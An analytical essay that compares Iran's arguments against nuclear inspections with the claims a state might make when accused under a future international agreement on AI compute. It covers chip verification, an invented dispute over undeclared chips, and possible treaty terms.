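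Iran had already promised in Article II most of what the last sentence demanded, though "never" could be read as applying even if Iran lawfully left the treaty. But more than a hundred other countries have made the same promise, and the sentence named only Iran. Meanwhile, Viet had removed a paragraph on North Korea, which has built nuclear weapons, and a reference to the agency's safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected to both. Iran could fairly complain that North Korea, which has a nuclear-armed protector, had more success keeping its name out of the text.

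That does not make the paragraph inaccurate. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance a year earlier, and many governments wanted the conference to say so. If it is unfair to name Iran but not North Korea, the better remedy is to restore the paragraph on North Korea.

On the final afternoon, Viet could have put a text to the conference and forced any objector to block it publicly. That would probably have been Iran if the text kept the sentence about Iran, or the United States if it didn't. He chose not to submit a text, and told reporters that "No one [state] blocked consensus," because he had never asked for it. This spared both governments from having to object, but it also means that nobody knows how many delegations would have supported Iran.

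The American delegate blamed Iran for the failure to reach consensus, saying that the United States had been ready to accept the last draft and accusing other states of having "bowed to a violator's demands". The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) instead attributes the failure to the references to Iran that the United States insisted on. Both accounts are partly right, since neither side would give way on the wording.

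Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that the document might have failed even without Iran's opposition. The five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove disarmament commitments. The last draft no longer said that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely, and it called for "constructive dialogue" where the treaty requires negotiations. Elbahtimy found that many of the treaty's usual supporters had lost enthusiasm for it by then.

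Afterwards Ireland issued a statement for a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, saying they had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States". Egypt and South Africa are leading members of the Non-Aligned Movement. The group's complaint resembles Iran's unequal-rights claim, but it was about disarmament, and the group did not suggest that the nuclear powers' failures excused Iran from inspection. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear-weapon states did not keep their own.

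But Iran was doing more than defending itself against unfair treatment. The United States proposed saving the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. These would have made nuclear-weapon states discuss their disarmament reports with other governments. Japan supported the proposal, Russia and China spoke against it, and Chatham House says Iran also helped block it. A state campaigning against unequal rights would normally want the nuclear powers to answer questions about their arsenals, although Iran may have objected to saving one part of a package just after losing another.

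### What an abstention means

After the Board's vote in November 2025, Iran's foreign ministry said that about half the members had rejected the resolution, according to Iran Daily's *Tehran decries IAEA’s ‘illegal’ resolution, vows countermeasures*. Three members had voted against it. The ministry also counted the 12 abstentions as rejections, which still made only 15 of 35.

Abstaining does little to help Iran, because the Board does not count abstentions. A government that thought the Board had no right to demand access could say so by voting no, as Cuba used to do. Fear of American retaliation may lead some governments that privately agree with Iran to abstain, but it cannot explain why almost none of the governments that defy Washington on other matters vote no. South Africa, for example, took Israel to the International Court of Justice in 2023 over its conduct in Gaza, but has only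 ever abstained or voted yes on Iran.

Anger about the June 2025 strikes must matter to some of the abstainers, as the BRICS statement suggests. But it cannot be the main explanation for the abstentions, because the same number of members abstained in November 2025 as in November 2024, seven months before the strikes.

Concern for their own nuclear rights explains some non-aligned states' votes better than others. Brazil enriches uranium, and neither Brazil nor Egypt has accepted the Additional Protocol, so both have reason to worry when the Board treats a voluntary measure as an obligation, which it nearly did in 2005. In September 2026 the sponsors asked only that the Director General report a breach of the ordinary safeguards agreement, and both countries already have such agreements in force. That makes their abstentions harder to explain as a defence of their rights.

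Ties to a great power can sway a government's vote either way. The only non-aligned members to vote no since 2020 have been Burkina Faso and Niger, whose military rulers broke with France and turned to Russia for support. For a government that depends on both camps, abstaining is often the safest choice. Egypt, India, Pakistan and South Africa also abstained when the Board demanded in September 2022 that Russia leave the Zaporizhzhia plant, according to UBN's *The IAEA has demanded that Russia withdraw its troops*. Their abstentions probably don't mean that all four accepted Russia's reasons for occupying the plant. Egypt and South Africa had supported the resolution against Iran three months earlier, so they were then more cautious about opposing Russia than about opposing Iran.

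Governments most often explain their votes by saying they prefer talks. India voted yes in 2005 but said it wanted to leave time for them. After the November 2025 vote, Pakistan's foreign ministry said it opposed escalation and supported reviving the 2015 deal. It also affirmed Iran's right to enrich uranium, which is about as far as any abstainer has gone towards Iran's position. An Iran Daily headline listed Pakistan among the countries opposing the resolution, but Pakistan was not one of the three that voted no.

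Governments may also say they prefer talks as a polite cover for any of the other motives. Still, a preference for talks fits their behaviour better than agreement with Iran does. Several governments became more cautious when the Board moved from asking questions to finding Iran in breach, and the sponsors gained votes in 2026 after waiting more than a year and promising that a deal was still possible.

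Non-aligned governments on the Security Council did not unite behind Iran either. In late September 2025, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay in restoring UN sanctions, which would have left more time for talks. Of the six Non-Aligned Movement members then on the Council, only Algeria and Pakistan voted for the delay. Guyana abstained, and Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted against it, according to the United Nations.

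In *Nuclear Politics and the Non-Aligned Movement: Principles vs. Pragmatism* (2012), William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova describe a similar gap between the Movement's common positions and its members' decisions. In their account, members share long-standing beliefs about disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy but often follow national interests when they must decide. This would explain how a government could endorse a paragraph friendly to Iran and vote against Iran at the same meeting.

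Tanya Ogilvie-White looked for effects outside the votes in *International Responses to Iranian Nuclear Defiance* (2007). She argued that Iran had exploited existing tensions among NPT members by describing the pressure to stop enriching as part of a wider plan to deny nuclear technology to the developing world. This angered many non-aligned governments and made some important ones more resistant to new non-proliferation measures, though she also saw signs that their positions were softening.

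If she is right, counting votes understates what Iran achieved. A government can think that Iran should answer the inspectors and still conclude from Iran's treatment that it should not accept more inspections itself. Egypt has made a similar argument about Israel and the Additional Protocol. Iran's argument may therefore have done more to discourage other states from accepting further inspections than to excuse Iran from its existing commitments.

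### Experiments on whataboutism

Political scientists have tested how the public responds to a related tactic, "whataboutism", which means answering criticism by pointing to the critic's own misdeeds. *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), by Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin, reports a series of survey experiments in the United States. Chow and Levin measured how Americans' views of their government's criticism of a foreign state changed when they also saw a reply accusing the United States of something comparable.

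The replies reduced approval of the American position and support for punishments such as economic sanctions. Replies about similar and recent misdeeds had the strongest effects. Which country made the accusation mattered little, and American attempts to answer the accusation often failed to reverse these effects.

These results suggest that Iran's complaint about the bombing of safeguarded sites would be more persuasive than its complaint about Israel's arsenal. The bombing is recent, and the United States took part in it and later sponsored the resolutions demanding access. Israel's arsenal is decades old, and most of the governments criticising Iran in Vienna did not build it, so mentioning it is only loosely whataboutism unless Iran adds that those governments protect Israel from inspection. The experiments also suggest that Iran's record of concealment would not stop people from listening,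 and that Grossi's reply about Israel's legal status might not persuade many of them.

But this is only indirect evidence about non-aligned governments. Chow and Levin asked Americans to judge criticism by their own government. A diplomat from Ghana or Thailand has no such tie to the accusing government and may already have believed the accusation against it. Governments also have technical staff who read the agency's reports, and they must consider trade, alliances and what their neighbours will do. Survey respondents can disapprove of sanctions without facing consequences, and they don't have to live next to a country that has stopped accounting for its uranium.

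The experiments also measured support for a policy, not beliefs about what the accused state is obliged to do. An American who reads about the bombing of Natanz may reasonably become less willing to punish Iran and still think it should let inspectors in. Many non-aligned governments seem to take a similar position.

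## How a state accused under an AI agreement could use the same claims

No treaty yet gives international inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre. The closest equivalents are modest understandings between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's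 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026) reported that the United States did not join them. Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed international regulation, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). On 4 December the White House said American developers had promised to set minimum oversight standards by the end of January and to hire an outside auditor, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). That deal is between the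 companies and their own government, and it gives other countries' inspectors no role.

So nobody has yet had an AI inspection to refuse. But researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors would look at, and interest in their work is growing. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

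### What inspectors would check

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips because they are easier to find and count than software.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Inspectors must check that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and that the state is not doing any more in secret. The second task covers both hidden data centres and unexplained activity in known ones. They propose six layers of verification:

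- security features built into the chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that estimate how much computing a building is doing
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

With power meters, for example, the operator would declare every job its chips had run. Inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs on computers they trusted, then check that the declared jobs added up to the total implied by the meter readings. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

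*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that, in the meantime, physical inspections of data centres can often make up for immature technology. Some checks could start sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where exported chips are, who is using them and for what, and estimates that exporters and governments could introduce all of them in about a year.

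The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft measures computing power mainly in units of the H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. The amount of computing in a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

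| Subject | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Register of these chips | Due within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice and prior approval |
| Training runs above 10²² operations | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
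| Training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times as much computing.

An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement. They would both have to agree before inspectors could visit a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues compare this council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that board has a veto. The council would be more like a UN Security Council with only two members, each holding a veto.

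### Complaints that governments already make

Governments already complain of unequal treatment over AI, mostly about access to chips. According to Baker and colleagues, the United States was controlling exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries in 2025, which affected harmless uses as well as the military uses it targeted. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls with a rule that sorted all countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy freely, China and other rivals could buy almost nothing, and all other countries faced caps. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group and objected, as did the European Commission. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before most of it had taken effect.

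China objects to the export controls and to being left out. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China could now also cite a November 2026 agreement between the United States and eight partners to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, reported in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

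China has a point about the export controls, which restrict chips by destination and so affect hospitals and universities as well as armies. But China also uses export controls, and in 2025 it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

Poorer countries could reasonably ask why they should accept inspection under rules they had no part in writing. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them.

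### An invented dispute over 60,000 chips

Suppose a treaty much like the institute's draft is in force, and one of its parties declares 200,000 chips, each as powerful as an H100. Its electricity use and import records suggest that it has 260,000. Inspectors ask to enter a military data centre where they think the other 60,000 might be. A country that never joined the treaty has 400,000 similar chips that nobody inspects. The accused government refuses the visit and makes all five of Iran's claims.

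The discrepancy would matter because the chips could quickly exceed the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. At half that speed, 60,000 of them would do about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit in a little over nine hours. In a month they could train a model with more than 70 times the permitted computing.

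#### The evidence claim

The accused government might begin by attacking the estimate, as Iran attacked the documents Israel had taken from Tehran. It could have a good case. Suppose the government has declared 200,000 chips, its data centres draw 364 megawatts, and analysts allow 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The analysts would estimate 260,000 chips. But if old buildings with poor cooling push the true figure up to 1.82 kilowatts, the same electricity would supply only the 200,000 declared. Some of the power might also be running ordinary computers.

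The import records are a useful second check, since bad cooling would not affect them, but a dealer may have re-exported some of the chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so the sales records would often come from an American company. If the United States is the accuser, the accused state will say that its rival supplied the evidence. Forging an invoice is also much easier than planting uranium with the right mixture of isotopes.

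The accused government may fairly demand to see the calculation and answer it. But it also has the meter readings, cooling plans and customs files, and if it withholds them while calling the estimate unreliable, it is evading the question. It also could not account for the missing chips just by saying they had broken, because under the institute's draft a broken chip is still counted until inspectors certify its destruction.

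Governments that remember the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 would sympathize with the accused state. So would countries that import most of their chips, since the same exporter could produce similar records about them.

Finding an undeclared stock of chips would show that a state had broken its duty to register them, but not what it had used them for. This is a major difference from Iran's case, because uranium enriched to 60 per cent has few civilian uses, while 60,000 chips might be running chatbots, forecasting the weather or designing drugs. Inspectors would need to find out what the chips had been doing, which takes a more intrusive inspection than counting them.

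Delay would also do more damage under an AI agreement. Inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad months after the site had been cleared, but an empty computer hall may hold no trace of what its machines computed. Electricity records would survive, but they show only how much power the building used. If the accused government kept inspectors out for three years, as Iran did at Parchin, they might find no other evidence.

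#### The sovereignty claim

The government would probably then say that inspectors have no right to inspect a military data centre. Whether that was legally correct would depend on the treaty. The institute's draft has no military exemption, but it does allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that such differences might hurt the agreement if states see them as unfair. The accused state could ask why its military site needs a visit when an American or Chinese one needs only automated monitoring.

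The accused state would have real secrets to protect. A military data centre may hold intelligence files, war plans and the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers, set during training, that make the model work. Someone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. By contrast, an inspector who studies a centrifuge may learn something about how to build one, but can't take home a working copy. Commercial data centres have the same problem, and also have trade secrets and customers' data to protect.

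None of this justifies refusing a count of the chips. Inspectors could read the serial numbers and fit a power meter without seeing a file or a screen. If the government rejected even that, its appeal to secrecy would look like an excuse. It might also have created the difficulty itself, for example by moving its chips onto a military base after signing the treaty, and would then deserve little sympathy. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can visit later.

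Many governments would share the accused state's basic worry about inspections, including the United States and China, which have the most to lose from a visit. They might support the accused state's right to restrict what inspectors see, but insist that it let the inspectors in.

#### The non-party claim

The 400,000 chips outside the treaty would give the accused state a better argument than Israel's arsenal gives Iran. Inspecting Iran is useful to its neighbours whatever Israel does. But a single country outside an AI agreement could train the dangerous model the agreement was meant to prevent, and the members would have given up military and commercial advantages for nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

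American officials have raised the same worry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's response to a question about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, and wondered whether China would pause too.

Timing would matter. Israel was already outside the NPT when Iran ratified it. If the non-party in this example already had 400,000 chips when the accused state signed, that state knew what it was accepting. But if the non-party had 50,000 then and bought the rest later, the bargain has changed, and the accused state can fairly ask to renegotiate or give notice that it is leaving.

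An accused state can't fairly stay in the agreement and hide 60,000 chips. The other members would then be wrong about two countries instead of one, and might start hiding chips of their own. An agreement can still be useful when a large country hasn't joined. If the danger is that a developer will lose control of a model, two unsupervised projects are riskier than one.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the government's attack on the evidence. Nobody has inspected the non-party, so the figure of 400,000 must itself come from power use, trade records or spies. If the government thinks such estimates are too weak to justify a visit to its own data centre, it can't consistently treat a similar estimate about the non-party as fact.

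Other members with advanced AI industries would be most likely to agree, because they too would be losing ground to the non-party. Countries with few chips have less to lose and would probably prefer inspections in both places.

#### The unequal-rights claim

If the treaty followed the institute's draft closely, this claim would be hard to answer. The United States and China would approve other countries' larger training runs, decide who could buy chip-making machines and amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Countries could also keep using models trained before the agreement, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. Countries that already had such models would keep them while others were barred from building their own, as with nuclear weapons under the NPT's 1967 cut-off date.

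The comparison is limited because developers have released many of those older models for anyone to download, while no nuclear-weapon state has made its bombs available to everyone. Latecomers could therefore use much of what they were forbidden to make. They would still depend on models that others had designed, which might not suit a government that wanted one trained on its own language or laws.

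Even if the treaty is unfair, that has no bearing on whether the accused state has 200,000 chips or 260,000. One way to test the complaint would be to offer to inspect all parties on the same terms. If the accused state still refused, it would be using the inequality as an excuse.

Countries such as India and Brazil, which have AI ambitions but would have no seat on a two-member council, would probably agree that the rules were unfair. Iran's experience suggests that they would be more likely to express sympathy for the accused state than to vote in its favor. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of past security agreements, lists balancing global representation with the interests of the leading AI nations as one of the problems that still need work.

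#### The attack claim

The institute's draft permits attacks on data centres, whereas no clause of the NPT allows one member to bomb another's nuclear sites. Under the draft, a party may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligent AI in breach of the agreement. The party should normally try sanctions and the Security Council first, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a "measured" attack. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as one precedent.

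The register of chips would help an attacker, because it gives the location of every large group of chips and the treaty's staff must pass everything they receive to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues even list as an advantage that chips gathered in a few places are easier to disable. The accused state could truthfully say that the treaty made it disclose where its chips are to the two countries most able to attack them.

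In the example nobody has attacked yet, so this is a reason to negotiate over who sees the locations. If a rival then bombed one of the declared data centres, the government would be justified in keeping inspectors away until the building was safe and the strikes had stopped. But, like Iran with its uranium, it would still be obliged to report how many chips had survived.

This claim would appeal to any government that could not defend its data centres against a great power. It might also worry states that do not object to inspection, because a treaty that allows force on "credible evidence" gives a lot of discretion to whoever judges the evidence.

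### Treaty terms that would answer the claims

Negotiators could answer many of these claims in advance, but each answer would impose a burden, and much of it would fall on the most powerful countries.

#### Equal inspection of the leading states

The treaty could apply the same rules to every country and assign inspectors roughly in proportion to the number of chips each country has. Most inspectors would then work in the United States and China. No government should be able to veto an inspection on its own territory. The treaty could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it.

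Equal inspection would greatly weaken the unequal-rights claim, but it may be the hardest term to get. American and Chinese companies would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of the most valuable buildings in the world, and Trump has already rejected international regulation in general. If a treaty required equal inspection, the United States and China, the two members it needs most, might never join.

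Without a veto, a hostile group of states could also use repeated inspections to harass a rival, so the treaty would need a cap on visits. Caps are hard to negotiate. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. They settled that summer for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

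#### Rules on outside intelligence

Inspectors should be free to ask questions based on a tip from anyone, including an enemy, but the treaty could forbid a finding of violation based on the tip alone. The accuser would have to give the technical staff its data and method, and the staff would try to reproduce the result from another source. The accused state would see the calculation, though perhaps not the source, and have a short time to answer. The institute's draft allows five days to clarify a concern, which would be long enough to produce the meter readings in the invented case.

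The treaty should also make refusing a valid inspection a breach in itself, an option Baker and colleagues mention in a footnote. The council could then act on the refusal without claiming to know what was in the building.

These rules would require intelligence agencies to give up some secrecy. An agency that explains how it estimated a data centre's power use also tells the target how to hide it next time. Some agencies would rather withhold what they know, and inspectors would lose good leads. The five days would also give a guilty government time to start moving chips. The institute's draft partly addresses this by letting officials watch a suspected site and search vehicles leaving it, but only during the 24 hours before an inspection.

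#### Managed access

The two sides could agree on a sequence of steps for inspecting the military data centre. Staff would cover the screens and any unrelated equipment. Inspectors would bring in no electronics of their own, count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers and seal a meter onto the power supply. The inspectors would leave if the numbers matched the register.

If inspectors found extra chips, they would need to know what the chips had computed. Harack and colleagues suggest a method that would protect the data. While the chips run, the chips or the network equipment around them produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short code that fixes the data without revealing it. The state later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured. There, the code proves that the state has brought the right data, a program checks whether the computation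 broke the rules, and only the result of that check leaves the building.

That would solve the problem of copied weights well, but nobody has built it at scale. The accused state might also suspect that the monitoring devices were spying on it. Harack and colleagues think simple devices outside the chips would be easier to trust, because both sides could examine them or make them together. A finished advanced chip is too complex to check completely without destroying it.

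Until the technology is ready, governments must either show inspectors more than they would like or accept weaker assurance. If inspectors only count chips, a government could run a forbidden training job on properly declared ones. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

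#### A ban on attacking inspected sites

Members could promise not to attack any data centre that was open to inspection, whether with missiles or by hacking. India and Pakistan, though enemies, have a similar agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992.

The treaty should also say what happens if somebody breaks the promise. For example, the technical staff would have to report the attack and name the attacker if they could, so that a majority friendly to the attacker could not keep the attack quiet. The damaged state would send a list of surviving and missing chips within 30 days of the fighting ending. Inspectors would return on a date both sides had agreed on, and no member could strike the site while they were there. The institute's draft sets conditions for ending an attack but does not explain how inspectors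 would get back into a damaged building.

A ban on attacking declared sites would remove the threat of force there, which Scher and colleagues consider essential to stopping a determined violator. A government could also use a declared site as a shelter, letting inspectors into one part while it trained a forbidden model in another. The treaty could limit this risk by withdrawing protection from any site that refused inspection, but the members would then have to agree on who decides whether a site has refused. If one powerful state could decide alone, the ban would offer very little protection.

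#### A remedy if a non-party passes a threshold

The treaty could state in advance what members may do if a non-party gets too far ahead. Suppose it set the threshold at 300,000 chips. Once the technical staff found that a non-party had passed it, the members would meet within 30 days and could vote to raise every member's limit by the same amount. Registration and inspection would continue. In the invented case, the accused government could have asked for that vote, and would have had much less excuse for hiding chips.

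This does answer the non-party claim, but it weakens the agreement just when the danger is growing. Members would respond to one reckless project by allowing several larger ones. A member that wanted higher limits would have a reason to exaggerate the non-party's stock of chips, and without inspectors in that country, nobody could easily prove the member wrong. The non-party would also gain some control over a treaty it had refused to join, because it could loosen everyone's limits by buying more chips.

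The institute's draft does the opposite and normally denies chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties. That would slow a non-party down and give it a reason to join. It would do less against a country that already had 400,000 chips or could make its own, and it would deprive hospitals and universities in non-party countries as well as their governments. Those countries would then have the same complaint that China and Poland have made about American export controls.

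Another option is to delay the treaty's limits until countries with, say, 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips have joined. No member would then have to hold back while a large rival carried on. But any country with more than a tenth of the chips could block the limits by staying out, and every developer would have a reason to train its largest models before the limits took effect.
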